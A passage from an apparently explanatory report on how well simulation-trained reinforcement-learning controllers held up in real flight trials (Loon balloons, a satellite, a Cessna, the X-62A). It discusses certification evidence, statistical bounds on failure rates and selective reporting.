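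In July 2019, Loon flew one balloon with a learned policy above Peru and another nearby with its conventional controller. The learned policy stayed closer to the target throughout, but with only one balloon each, luck with the wind could have contributed. The company then tested a newer policy over the Pacific for 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours. This policy kept the balloons within 50 kilometres of their target more often than the conventional controller and used less power. The comparison is more convincing because Loon chose a place where the conventional controller was known to work very well.

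An additional safety layer restricted the policy's actions, and the policy later went into normal operation. Candido calls this the first deployment of reinforcement learning in a production aerospace system, as far as the team knew. The task was forgiving in that the policy acted from minute to minute and a poor choice usually meant drifting away from the target. The deployment is therefore good evidence that a policy can handle uncertain surroundings for weeks, but weaker evidence that a controller can correct an aircraft's attitude within a second.

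A policy can perform well on a real vehicle without being trained in a detailed simulator. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Evolving Flight Controller for Fixed-Wing Uncrewed Aircraft* reports training a policy on a simple linear model of a small aircraft and then using it in 15 flight tests. The policy was trained only to hold a cruising speed and altitude, but the tests also included changes to both. Linear models are usually accurate near the condition for which engineers derive them, so they suit gentle cruising flight. The result supports judging a simulator's fidelity against the task, but it would not justify using the same model for stall recovery.

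The X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, has attracted the most publicity. The American defence research agency DARPA (2023) reports that four organisations flew different AI algorithms on it over several sorties, with a safety pilot ready to take control. The programme had skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more. In September 2023, the algorithms flew the X-62A against a human-piloted jet in a mock air battle, according to Johns Hopkins APL, one of the four organisations.

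These accounts do not include the comparison of predicted and measured performance that a certification authority would need, so the table below leaves out the X-62A. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the aircraft did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. The Aviationist (2026), citing company statements, reports that in more recent tests Lockheed Martin's engineers developed and tested updates within hours and sent them to the aircraft in the field. That speed is valuable for research, but under Level A of the Delft framework, each such update to a policy would need a new certification.

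### The trials compared

| | InnoCube satellite | Cessna Citation | Loon balloons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | In simulation, then fixed for flight | In flight, starting afresh in each trial | In simulation |
| Simulator | Model of the satellite, refined with telemetry | Nonlinear aircraft model, used for tuning and clearance | The company's own balloon simulator |
| What varied in simulation | Rotational inertia, sensor errors, magnetic effects, orbit and initial rotation | Aerodynamics, inertia and centre of gravity | Winds |
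| Main real trial | 13 manoeuvres in two sessions of up to 15 minutes | 21 short trials | 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours |
| Simulation against reality | Accuracy similar; settling took 1.8 times as long in orbit | Passed simulated checks; 5 of 21 flights failed | Better than the conventional controller in both |
| Known mismatch | Unresponsive wheels and false speed readings | Wrong estimates of the aircraft's response | Inaccurate wind forecasts |
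| Safeguards | Automatic shutdown, speed and torque limits, short sessions | Pilots aboard, agreed airspace, one axis at a time | Safety layer around the policy |

None of the three published a replay of recorded commands like Project Bluebird's. Djebko and colleagues came closest by simulating each manoeuvre from its real starting attitude and rotation, but the policy chose new commands in response to the simulated satellite. The longer settling times therefore combine the simulator's errors with the policy's responses to them. Replaying the recorded wheel commands would separate the two, and the team has published the telemetry.

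### How far a successful trial can go

A real trial can include effects missing from the simulator, such as the satellite's unresponsive wheels, but it provides little evidence about rare failures. Success in all 13 manoeuvres is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability of up to 21% per manoeuvre. Loon's trial was much longer, but under the same sampling bound that applies to simulated runs, even 3,000 hours without a serious failure would only show that the failure rate is below about one per 1,000 hours. The strictest certification target for component failures is a million times lower.

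The hours are also evidence only for conditions like those in the trial. The Cessna started each trial in steady flight, and most of the satellite's manoeuvres began with almost no rotation, which is reasonable for early experiments. But for turbulence or recovery from an upset, an applicant still has to rely on the simulator, which the trial has not checked in those conditions. A few flights in the roughest conditions that the pilots consider safe would be more informative for this purpose than many more in calm air.

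Safety pilots make such flights possible, but their interventions make failures harder to count. If a pilot takes over in two out of 50 trials, counting both as failures gives a failure rate of 4%, while leaving them out gives zero failures in 48. Either figure could be wrong, because the policy might have recovered in one case and crashed in the other. The applicant should agree on a rule with the authority before the trials begin, and the safer rule is to count every intervention as a failure.

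Successful demonstrations are also more likely to lead to papers and announcements, so readers see an incomplete record. If ten teams each had a policy that succeeded in 80% of manoeuvres, each team would have a 21% chance of completing seven in a row, and about two of the ten could truthfully report a perfect series. If only those two published, the method would look more reliable than it is. Konatala and colleagues set a better example by listing all 21 Citation trials in order, including those in which the controller pushed the wrong way. An authority could require the same list from every applicant, along with any aborted flights and software changes between trials.
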